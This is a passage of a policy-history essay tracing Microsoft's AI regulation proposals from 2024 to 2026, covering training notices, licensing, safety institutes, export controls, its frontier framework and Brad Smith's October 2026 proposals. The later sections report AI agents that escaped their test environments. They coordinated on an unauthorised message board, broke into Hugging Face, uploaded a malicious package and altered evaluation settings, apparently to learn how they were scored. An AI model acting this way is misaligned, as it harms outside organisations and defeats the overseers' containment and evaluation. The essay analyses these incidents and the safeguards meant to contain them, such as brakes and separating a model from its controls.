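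A missing notice is fairly easy to investigate because the governments know which company to ask, but a false one is harder. For example, Norwood might have declared only 5 trillion tokens, which gives the 1.2 × 10²⁵ in the third row. Calder's figure is three times as high, but it does not show whether Norwood used more data, built a larger model or trained two models.

Small differences would mean very little because Calder knows the chip-hours exactly but has to estimate how fast the chips ran. If each chip can perform at most 250 trillion operations per second, and Calder thinks the chips ran at 30% to 50% of that speed, its estimate will range from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

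The last row is the dangerous case because the loopholes in the 2023 scheme remain. Norwood could split the work between four providers, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, train in its own data centre and tell no one, or use a provider outside the network. Even from a perfect match, the governments learn only that a large model is coming.

### What remained of the 2023 plan

Microsoft kept most parts of its 2023 scheme but changed their order and the people in charge.

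| | May 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new US agency | Each company's home government, with help from safety institutes |
| Advance notice of training | A condition of the model licence | The first duty, before any approval |
| Reports from compute providers | One possible approach | A main part of the scheme |
| Highly capable models | Licence | Approval, at a later stage |
| Compute providers | Licence | Licence, at a later stage |
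| AI that controls infrastructure | Compulsory safety brakes and a licensed data centre | A warning about systems without safety brakes, but no new requirement |

Smith left the reports on compute use out of his Senate testimony, but Microsoft's 2024 plan relied on them to check a developer's notice.

Microsoft softened the language of the model licence more than its substance. It now wrote that governments "could" require developers to pass safety tests, and it referred to approval or certification. But if licensed compute providers may not serve unapproved developers, a developer without its own data centre could not lawfully rent the machines it needs, so the approval would work as a licence. Microsoft's real concession was to delay this stage, giving no date for it and making it depend on progress in testing.

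Microsoft's plan no longer included a new American agency or the international agencies from the Brussels speech. Microsoft may have been adapting to what was politically possible. The Senate was moving away from a comprehensive AI law, while the executive order and the AI Act had already introduced reporting requirements that a network could build on.

The September update gave more weight to research. Microsoft had held or joined more than a dozen discussions of the book, in which experts urged governments to close the gaps where policy had moved faster than science. Some also suggested learning from the regulation of medicines and cybersecurity. Concern about weak science supports the decision to postpone approval, since critics of licensing had complained in 2023 that nobody had reliable tests. There is less reason to delay the licence for compute providers, because experts already knew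 how to check a data centre's security.

### Speed without a treaty

The Carnegie Endowment had made the theoretical case for such a network in March 2024. It expected a "regime complex" for AI, meaning overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, the IPCC, development banks and groups of cities. Microsoft used the same term in the foreword to its book, and its four functions closely resemble Carnegie's.

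A regime complex can start without a treaty. Britain and the United States signed their agreement on testing about five months after founding their safety institutes, whereas the IAEA opened more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. Membership can also vary by subject. Almost every country could take part in a scientific report, while a few with advanced AI companies could exchange notices of training runs. Each institution can change its rules as the technology changes without renegotiating the whole arrangement.

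Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Global AI governance* that strengthening existing institutions was the most realistic course. They thought proposals for an IAEA or IPCC for AI took too little account of rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international bodies.

Their evidence also shows how little voluntary agreements can achieve. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed policy tools into practice. The others faced no penalty. The G20 countries all support fairness in AI, yet Roberts and colleagues found that the EU took this to mean banning facial recognition technologies, while China permitted systems that identify people's ethnicity.

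### Gaps in the network

The Carnegie Endowment acknowledged two disadvantages of a network. Nobody is in charge, so the institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave problems to one another. Governments can also pick the forum that suits them best or set up a rival one.

Gaps and overlaps in a network matter more for some functions than for others. Two overlapping skills programmes waste some money, but a single gap in a system of training notices lets a developer avoid reporting. Microsoft wanted "safety and security rules that are impermeable", an idea it credited to an essay that Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had published in December 2023, before Suleyman joined the company. A network that countries can join or leave as they like is a poor way to achieve that.

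China is the most obvious gap. A Chinese company that trains a model in China on Chinese-owned machines would not have to tell any government in the network, and no provider in the network would notice. China has started its own AI Safety Network, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*. The Carnegie Endowment thought Britain was wise to invite China to its 2023 summit, but exchanging information about commercial secrets with a country is harder than inviting it to a summit. Roberts and colleagues recalled that a Chinese delegate complained to the UN Security Council that US export controls were undermining cooperation on AI. But the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*.

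Microsoft's plan also depended heavily on home governments. When Trump revoked the executive order, the network immediately lost its most important source of notices, before any exchange of them had begun. Other countries had no grounds to object, because the United States had never promised to keep its reporting rule. A treaty might not have changed the result, but leaving one usually takes time and gives the other members a chance to respond.

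### From safety to measurement

On 21 May 2024, four days after Microsoft published its book, governments at a summit in Seoul announced that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not become members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

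In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations. This description fits the first step of Microsoft's plan, in which they would write standards and tests, better than it fits the later ones. Institutes usually need a developer's cooperation to get access to the models they test. Tech Policy Press noted fears that such close ties would lead to regulatory capture, and those fears would be more serious if the institutes' standards decided who received approval.

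The British and American institutes, and then the network itself, soon dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* linked that change to a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

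The members still study dangerous capabilities, so the new name does not mean that they stopped working on safety. It does describe their common work more accurately. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which is for outside evaluators of AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it covers how to:

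- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- make results from different evaluators comparable
- bring out a model's full abilities, so that a clumsy test does not make it look weaker than it is
- keep records and find errors.

This guidance is valuable groundwork for Microsoft's plan. If two institutes give the same model different amounts of time or different tools, they may reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous, and neither country will want to recognise the other's approval. But the guidance only advises evaluators. The network still has no system for exchanging training notices, and it does not license anyone.

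Germany's plan for an AI security institute illustrates what is missing. Its National Security Council decided to create the institute in June 2026, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to attack the financial system. Wählisch (2026) observed in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that four cities were competing to host it, but the government had not yet settled more important questions, such as what should happen when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk.

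### The Hiroshima reports

Microsoft's second outcome was interoperable regulation, for which it relied mainly on the code of conduct that the G7 had agreed on in October 2023 through the Hiroshima AI process. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting on a system's limits. By May 2024, 49 countries had joined a group of "friends" of the process.

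A company can easily promise to follow eleven general actions, so the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor them. Microsoft hoped the OECD would finish a common reporting format in time for regulators to use it in applying the AI Act and the executive order. A developer could then prepare one set of documents for several countries. Microsoft also thought the format might eventually support mutual recognition.

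The OECD launched it in February 2025, after the executive order had been revoked, and published 25 reports that year. A simpler second version followed in May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, companies and other organisations submitted another 31 reports from June to September. Some questions now have tick boxes as well as space for an explanation, so that readers can compare the answers. The OECD hoped the changes would encourage small and medium-sized firms to take part (OECD, 2026).

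Microsoft's own report appeared in October 2026. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company had also helped prepare the new version through an informal task force.

The reports are public and cover the same questions, which makes them more useful than separate corporate brochures. But the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff check only whether the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. If Norwood ticks a box saying it tests its models for biological risks, a reader can see which competitors ticked the same box but not how good anyone's tests are.

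FATF sends assessors to find out whether a country's measures work. An equivalent for the Hiroshima code would need assessors with access to companies' test results, and fewer companies would probably volunteer. The present scheme shows well what companies consider normal practice, and regulators could borrow from it, but it is not yet a basis for one country to accept another's approval of a model.

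### The UN advisory body

The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton served on it in a personal capacity, so the body's recommendations were not the company's.

The body also favoured several institutions over one. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the body's interim report of December 2023 assumed there would be more than one but left open how closely they should be connected. Besides the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, the final report of September 2024 proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. Governments adopted only part of this in the Global Digital Compact that month. According to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, the compact only started an exploration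 of how to fund help for developing countries.

The proposals cover three of Microsoft's four functions fairly well: scientific consensus, common standards and access to resources. They do not include advance notice of large training runs or any other close monitoring of developers. The advisory body considered an international agency with powers to verify and enforce rules, but did not recommend one. It thought governments might need one if AI's risks became more serious.

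## 2025 to early 2026: national competitiveness and infrastructure

Microsoft's 2024 plan had postponed licences to a later stage without a date. From January 2025 to early 2026, Smith left them out of his main policy texts, though he did not retract the earlier proposals. He wanted the US government to speed up building permits, expand the electricity grid, train workers and relax its limits on chip exports.

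### The January essay

Smith set out the new priorities on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), he compared AI to electricity and urged the United States to build AI infrastructure, teach people to use AI and export American AI to friendly countries. Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

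The $80 billion figure got a lot of attention but was not a great surprise. The financial year had begun in July 2024 and, as GeekWire pointed out, Microsoft had already reported $20 billion of capital spending for the first quarter. At that rate, spending for the full year would total $80 billion.

Smith asked for more federal money for basic research, especially through the National Science Foundation, and for a national strategy on AI skills. He based his case for exports on the history of telecommunications equipment. American and European companies had set the early standards, but China's Huawei, helped by state subsidies, took over many markets in developing countries. A country that builds on one supplier's technology tends to stay with it, so Smith expected the first mover to win in AI. He therefore wanted "pragmatic" export controls and warned against slowing American companies with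 "heavy-handed regulations".

Smith's essay proposes neither licences nor a new agency. Smith praised regulatory cooperation among democracies, including the G7's work, and hoped that Trump would build on it. But he now presented such cooperation mainly as a reason for foreign customers to trust American products. In Brussels in 2023, he had wanted the G7 to agree on a code that included licences.

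### Limits on chip exports

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The closest allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, while second-tier countries faced limits on quantity. Smith objected on 27 February 2025 in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*. The second tier included Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where Microsoft had data centres, and customers there worried about getting enough computing power. Smith thought they would turn to China.

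He asked Trump to abolish the limits on quantity and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. He wanted to keep the security standards, under which advanced chips would go only to certified data centres whose operators prevented diversion to China and misuse by adversaries. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to enforce them.

These standards resemble the data-centre licence of 2023, which also covered security, customers and export controls. The main difference is that the licence was meant to help a regulator keep track of dangerous models, wherever their developers came from, while the export standards were meant to keep American technology away from China.

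Smith's claim about China was weaker than he made it sound, because in January he had described the chips China was offering to developing countries as scarce. A Polish company that could not buy enough American chips would therefore have had trouble getting many Chinese ones. The danger was more plausible in the longer term, as Chinese production grew.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that replacing it with separate deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, which the government did not have the staff to handle.

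Microsoft benefited from case-by-case licensing in the UAE. In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to ship Nvidia chips equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100 model. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under Biden-era licences. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that Trump had said the most advanced chips would not leave the United States.

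The total, 81,900, is large enough to matter for safety as well as trade. If each A100 sustained a hundred trillion operations per second, together they could perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, more than six times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

On 3 November Microsoft said its investment in the UAE would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, including $1.5 billion in G42, the country's state-backed AI company. The two companies had signed a binding agreement in 2024, in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It requires them to meet US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and know-your-customer checks. This agreement came closest to putting Microsoft's 2023 ideas about data centres into practice, though as a contract between companies rather than a law.

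Smith explained the thinking behind it in a 9 July interview, CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). He offered the "123 agreements" on nuclear exports as an "intellectual template" for AI exports. Microsoft had cited these agreements a year earlier as a model for cooperation between safety institutes. More than 50 countries had them, and he thought they had worked well for seven decades. Like the comparison with the IAEA, this one suits chips better than the models trained on them.

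### Promises to Europe

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft announced five commitments to its European customers:

- It would increase its European data-centre capacity by 40% over two years and expand its operations in 16 countries.
- It would keep its services running during political conflicts.
- It would continue to protect the privacy of European data.
- It would help defend Europe against cyberattacks.
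- It would support European competitiveness, including open-source developers.

The second and most unusual commitment was to fight in court any government order to suspend Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. Microsoft would also store copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a court forced the company to suspend its services.

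These measures would help only in some situations. A court case can take months, and an American order might apply in the meantime. The partners could run the stored code, but they would soon need security updates that Microsoft might not be allowed to provide. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, wondered whether the promises were "more theatre or reality". It also observed that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud.

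Microsoft asked governments for very little here beyond a successful end to the trade talks between the United States and the EU. It promised to obey European law, naming the Digital Markets Act and several cybersecurity laws but not the AI Act. It also wrote about keeping its "license to operate" in Europe, by which it meant public trust.

### Back before the Senate

Smith testified on 8 May 2025 at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China, alongside witnesses from OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), he distinguished between inventing a technology and spreading it through the economy, and argued that the countries that adopt a technology most widely gain more than the country that invents it.

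His most detailed requests concerned data centres. Permits often involved several agencies and took years, so he wanted fixed timelines and one lead agency to coordinate each application. Two months later, he told CSIS that Microsoft had between 850 and 900 permit applications under way worldwide on any given day. He also estimated that the country would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over a decade, and suggested using existing apprenticeship funds and tax incentives to do so.

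Smith asked Congress to support basic research, open government data to AI developers and pay for AI education. He repeated his February position on exports. The passage on Huawei matched the January essay almost word for word, but he replaced the reference to the G7 with "recent AI diplomacy efforts".

In 2023 Microsoft used the technology stack to decide which legal duties each kind of company should have. Smith returned to it in 2025 to show that companies at every layer depend on one another and need the government's support. He did not mention licences for AI.

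| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced models | Government licence | No new rule |
| Data centres | Licence, with duties on security and customers | Faster permits, a larger grid and more electricians |
| Government body | New AI regulator | Lead agency for building permits |
| Chip exports | Licensed data centres help to enforce controls | Security standards stay, limits on quantity go |
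| Government as a buyer | Suppliers of critical systems attest to safety practices | Agencies use more AI |
| Research | Shared computing for academics, open to allies | More federal funding and open government data |
| Other countries | Partners in regulating advanced models | Partners and customers in a race with China |

### Electricity bills and water

By the end of 2025, local opposition was increasingly the main obstacle to new data centres. On 13 January 2026, Smith responded with Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). He cited a forecast that American data centres would use 640 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2035, up from 200. He acknowledged that people did not want new jobs and tax revenue if they came with higher power bills or less water.

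Microsoft promised to ask utilities and state regulators to charge it enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, including new power lines. It also promised to put more water back into each district than it used there, train local workers, pay its property taxes without asking for a reduction, and publish water use for each data-centre region in the country. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) called the plan an attempt to head off customers' anger and said it was unclear how Microsoft would achieve its goals.

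Microsoft's promise on electricity depends partly on utilities, which decide what to build, and state commissions, which approve prices. Even if Microsoft pays for a power line, its neighbours may still pay more if its demand pushes up the regional price of electricity. Microsoft's answer was to add supply, and it had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, more than twice what it used there.

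Smith again asked governments for faster permits and grid connections, and for help with apprenticeships. He also wanted special electricity rates for very large users and common standards for reporting water use. Microsoft was therefore still willing to accept regulation, but of how data centres use power and water. The plan doesn't mention the safety of the models inside them or an AI agency. The only international body it mentions is the International Energy Agency, which made the forecast.

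### The company's own safety rules

Microsoft continued to work on dangerous capabilities in its own models. In February 2025 it published Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which grew out of a promise that it and fifteen other AI developers had made in May 2024. The framework covered three capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping them carry out destructive cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work, such as AI research, without human help. It worked as follows:

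1. Microsoft screened any model of its own that it expected to have frontier capabilities, and any with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, the main phase of training. It used benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering.
2. If a model did significantly better than existing ones, testers examined it for the three dangerous capabilities. They tried to bring out its full abilities, for example by training it further or giving it tools.
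3. They rated the risk from each capability as low, medium, high or critical.
4. Microsoft could release a model with low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards. It had to bring a high or critical risk down to medium or below first, and would pause development and deployment if it could not.
5. Senior executives or their delegates made the final decision.

Much of this matches the conditions of the 2023 model licence. But Microsoft gave no notice to a regulator, and the decision belonged to its executives, who had to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Their company would earn money from the model, while other people would bear most of the risk. An independent regulator would not have had that conflict of interest.

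The promise to pause was the strongest part of the framework. Microsoft repeated it in its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Outsiders would have a hard time checking the promise because they do not know which risks Microsoft found or how it decided that the safeguards were good enough.

A year later, under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft began screening every model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have fallen below the old compute threshold but exceeds the EU's. Microsoft also screens a model after training it further with more than a third of the compute originally used to train it. If another company trained the model and Microsoft does not know how much compute was used, it assumes 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the limit for further training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

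The new version defines the risk levels for weapons by who could get help. The risk is medium if a model gives some help with a known weapon to someone with a PhD in a related field. It is high if the model significantly helps such an expert develop a new kind of weapon, or helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known one. It is critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for people with little skill.

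Microsoft added two more dangers, loss of human control over a model and large-scale manipulation of people, but did not yet define risk levels for them. The first version required deeper tests at least every six months. The second requires them only when a model's risks change materially, though the initial screening still takes place at least twice a year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) said the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", which is hard to reconcile with dropping the six-month deadline.

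Laws and company frameworks had begun to influence each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that legislation used such frameworks as a reference, and assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Microsoft's framework began as a voluntary commitment, but by 2026 some of what it contained was also required by law.

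Microsoft also kept publishing annual transparency reports. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* described how a specialist team advised on high-risk uses of AI, including in growing areas such as health care and science. The 2026 report recorded more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in twelve months. These figures show that the internal programme was large, but they don't measure how strict it was.

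### Testing with the American and British institutes

In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let the American and British AI institutes test its frontier models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced its agreement with Microsoft on 5 May in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, along with agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. CAISI would evaluate the companies' models before release and research their capabilities and security.

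Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described plans to work with CAISI to develop shared data and methods for provoking unexpected behaviour in models and finding ways to misuse them. The company would also work with the British institute to study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft argued that companies could not do national security testing alone because they lacked expertise that governments had.

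This resembled the first step of Microsoft's 2024 plan, in which safety institutes would develop common tests. But Microsoft did not mention any power for either institute to stop a release. If CAISI found a serious problem, it could tell the company, but Microsoft's executives would decide what to do under their own framework.

### Why the emphasis changed

Microsoft's spending explains most of what Smith added. A company that plans to spend $80 billion a year on data centres needs permits, electricity, electricians and foreign customers, and these were his requests. Microsoft was already spending $20 billion a quarter by September 2024, before the political change. Its European figures also suggest that the expansion was already under way. If a further 40% growth over two years would bring capacity to more than double its 2023 level, capacity must have grown by at least 43% by spring 2025.

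The investment also gave Microsoft more to lose from a regulator that could close a data centre. Smith told CSIS that at the same rate the company would spend $400 billion in five years. But Microsoft already had a large cloud business when it asked for licences in 2023. A company can also want both faster building permits and a model licence, so the spending does not fully explain why the licence proposal disappeared.

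The change of administration explains that better. Smith wrote the January essay for the incoming government and repeatedly praised an AI order from Trump's first term. In February he agreed with Vice President JD Vance's call for "lighter regulations", a month after Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order. Trump also announced the electricity promise before Microsoft did, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*.

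Smith had started to change his position before the 2024 election, though the election probably sped up the change. The 2024 plan had already made licensing a distant goal. On 1 November 2024, four days before the election, Microsoft published an article that Smith and Nadella wrote with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two venture capitalists who had campaigned against strict AI rules.

The testing agreements are also consistent with this explanation. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) connected them with officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos and with the administration's July 2025 promise to test models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the White House was considering whether to require clearance for new models before release.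 Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, under Biden. Microsoft may have joined later partly because it had few frontier models of its own to test at the time.

Competition with China is a good explanation for Smith's position on exports, but DeepSeek did not prompt it. Smith made his whole argument about China on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before the Chinese company released R1, the model that alarmed American investors. His May testimony mentions DeepSeek only in a list of companies that develop models. DeepSeek's success may have made senators more receptive to talk of a race, but it did not change what Smith asked them to do.

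Foreign worries about dependence on American suppliers explain the European commitments. Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion* (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted to calm customers who feared that transatlantic tension would disrupt its services. Smith's promise to take his own government to court if necessary is also the best evidence that he did not simply follow the White House. But these worries do not explain why he stopped asking for licences, because they were about whether American services would stay available, which has little to do with the safety of frontier models.

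Alternatively, only the audience may have changed. In September 2023 Smith was commenting on the outline of a licensing bill, while in May 2025 the Commerce Committee had asked about the AI race, and witnesses normally answer the question they are asked. The Frontier Governance Framework, the transparency reports and the testing agreements show that Microsoft still took dangerous capabilities seriously, and Smith still wanted security standards for data centres abroad.

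But in 2023 Smith went beyond the senators' framework by asking for a data-centre licence. He also chose the subjects of his own articles, and none of the nine posts Microsoft lists under his name from September 2025 to March 2026 was about licensing advanced models. Five were about data centres or investments, two about AI training, one about unequal access to AI and one about a British competition inquiry. Microsoft thus changed its requests to governments a great deal and its policy for its own models fairly little.

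## 2026: the return to binding global safety rules

Smith began to ask for safety rules again in the summer of 2026. By then the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, using a law meant for other purposes. From July, AI agents also broke into outside organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

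### Release controls without published rules

In June 2026 an executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary process for examining advanced models before release. The government would get access up to 30 days in advance, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order explicitly avoided a licensing requirement.

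On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Both models became available again on 1 July. Officials also pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that the government had put the two companies through different processes within weeks and had published no standard for either.

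Smith told Nolan on the sidelines of a July summit that officials had been right to act on what they knew about Fable. By his account, they asked Anthropic to take it off the market, Anthropic refused, and they used export controls because they had no other tool. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and complained that businesses could not plan. He thought frontier models needed an assessment before release, and wanted the government to have enough power for that without being heavy-handed.

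Lawfare calls the American arrangement a licensing system in practice. It is not strictly one, because developers could still release a model unless officials objected. But the government had attached conditions to one release and reversed another, which are powers that normally come with a licence. Companies that saw this will probably ask officials before releasing anything important.

The arrangement lacks the protections that a licensing law usually gives applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. According to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

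Smith also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models alarmed foreign governments. One French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Smith thought they had mistaken an attempt to stop everyone's access for one aimed at foreigners. But he accepted that customers abroad would not buy American services unless they could rely on uninterrupted access, which had been his main worry in Europe the year before.

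### Agents that broke out of their tests

Later in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

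Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

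By mid-October, when Dublin hosted an international AI summit, these incidents dominated discussion of AI safety. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called them "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the incidents undermined trust in AI.

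The incidents explain the timing and urgency of Smith's October proposals better than their content. He had asked for safety brakes and licences in 2023, and had complained to Nolan about the lack of rules before the Hugging Face attack became known. He had also already used his favourite comparison in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), where he asked whether such a powerful technology should not have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. The new element was a duty to notify the victims of a break-in.

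Asking for a formal approval process was also much less politically risky for Microsoft in autumn 2026 than in 2025, when Smith left licences out of his main policy texts. The administration that had wanted lighter rules was now deciding which models could go on sale, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

### What Smith proposed in October

Smith set out his case in a BBC podcast released on 11 October and repeated it to reporters in Dublin two days later. He wanted "real and effective safety standards" that the public could trust, and said industry and governments had to act urgently, according to AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Constantin lists the three measures that he described to the BBC:

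- a safety brake for AI systems that control autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, held both by the companies that run the models and in the cloud
- a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell the victims when an agent breaks into their systems
- an evaluation of frontier models by government experts before release, which he considered the most important.

The federal government had just chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to study the audit reports. According to the accord, it might later make sense to turn these steps into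 law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other".

Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges such as this accord were a good step but no longer enough. The six companies Duball lists in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* do not include Microsoft, so Smith was criticising other companies' promise. The accord has no penalties, and its auditors work for the companies they examine. Smith's plan would also let a government see the test results itself.

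Smith explained his plan mostly in spoken remarks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, which lists the company's posts on the subject up to 27 October, includes none by him about these proposals. On 1 September, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* had called for compatible standards and "shared expectations" about how to evaluate and govern AI, but six weeks later Smith was asking for legal duties. Without a text like the 2023 blueprint, it is hard to say which models he wanted the rules to cover or how they would work.

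### Brakes for the model and the cloud

Smith had already said in June 2023 that he wanted safety brakes "at multiple layers" (Pitchers, 2023). The 2023 blueprint gave the first brake to the infrastructure operator, but in October 2026 he spoke instead of the company running the model. The change makes sense after the summer's incidents, when the agents were still with their developers and had no customer who could have stopped them.

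The brake may not have covered those incidents, though. In Constantin's account, it applies to AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, but OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, describes it more broadly, as a way to halt potentially harmful activity. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions. The broader one would cover far more systems, including many that can do little damage.

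Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, chose the broad version in a post on X. He wrote that any authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and that developers must "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He also wanted to separate the model from the mechanisms that govern its actions. This would mean that software outside the model decides which files, networks and tools it may use, and the model cannot change those settings.

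This deals better than the 2023 blueprint did with the objection that a capable AI might work around its brake, because it assumes that the model will try. But the brake has to actually be separate from the model. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Agents might also tamper with a brake on a computer they can reach.

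Smith also left open who may order the use of a brake in the cloud. In 2025 he promised European customers that Microsoft would go to court against any government order to suspend its services there. If the law required every cloud company to be able to stop a model at once, the US government could use that ability to enforce such an order. Foreign customers would want the rules to limit the brake to defined emergencies, and probably to let someone outside the US government check that an emergency exists.

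### Telling the victims

Smith modelled the second measure on data-breach laws, which require a company to tell people when someone has stolen their information. Under his 2023 plan, licensed developers would have reported problems to the government. Now he wanted a legal duty to tell both the government and the victims, whether or not the developer had a licence.

Suppose Norwood, the imaginary developer, is testing an agent on machines rented from Calder, the imaginary cloud company, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in another country. Norwood can stop the model. Calder can switch off the machines, which is cruder but works even if Norwood does not react. Either step stops the agent, because it cannot act without the model, but any program it has left on the hospital's computers will keep running. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded posed a similar danger, because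 shutting down a model does not remove what it has already published. The hospital therefore needs to hear about the break-in quickly, and Norwood may be the only one that knows about it.

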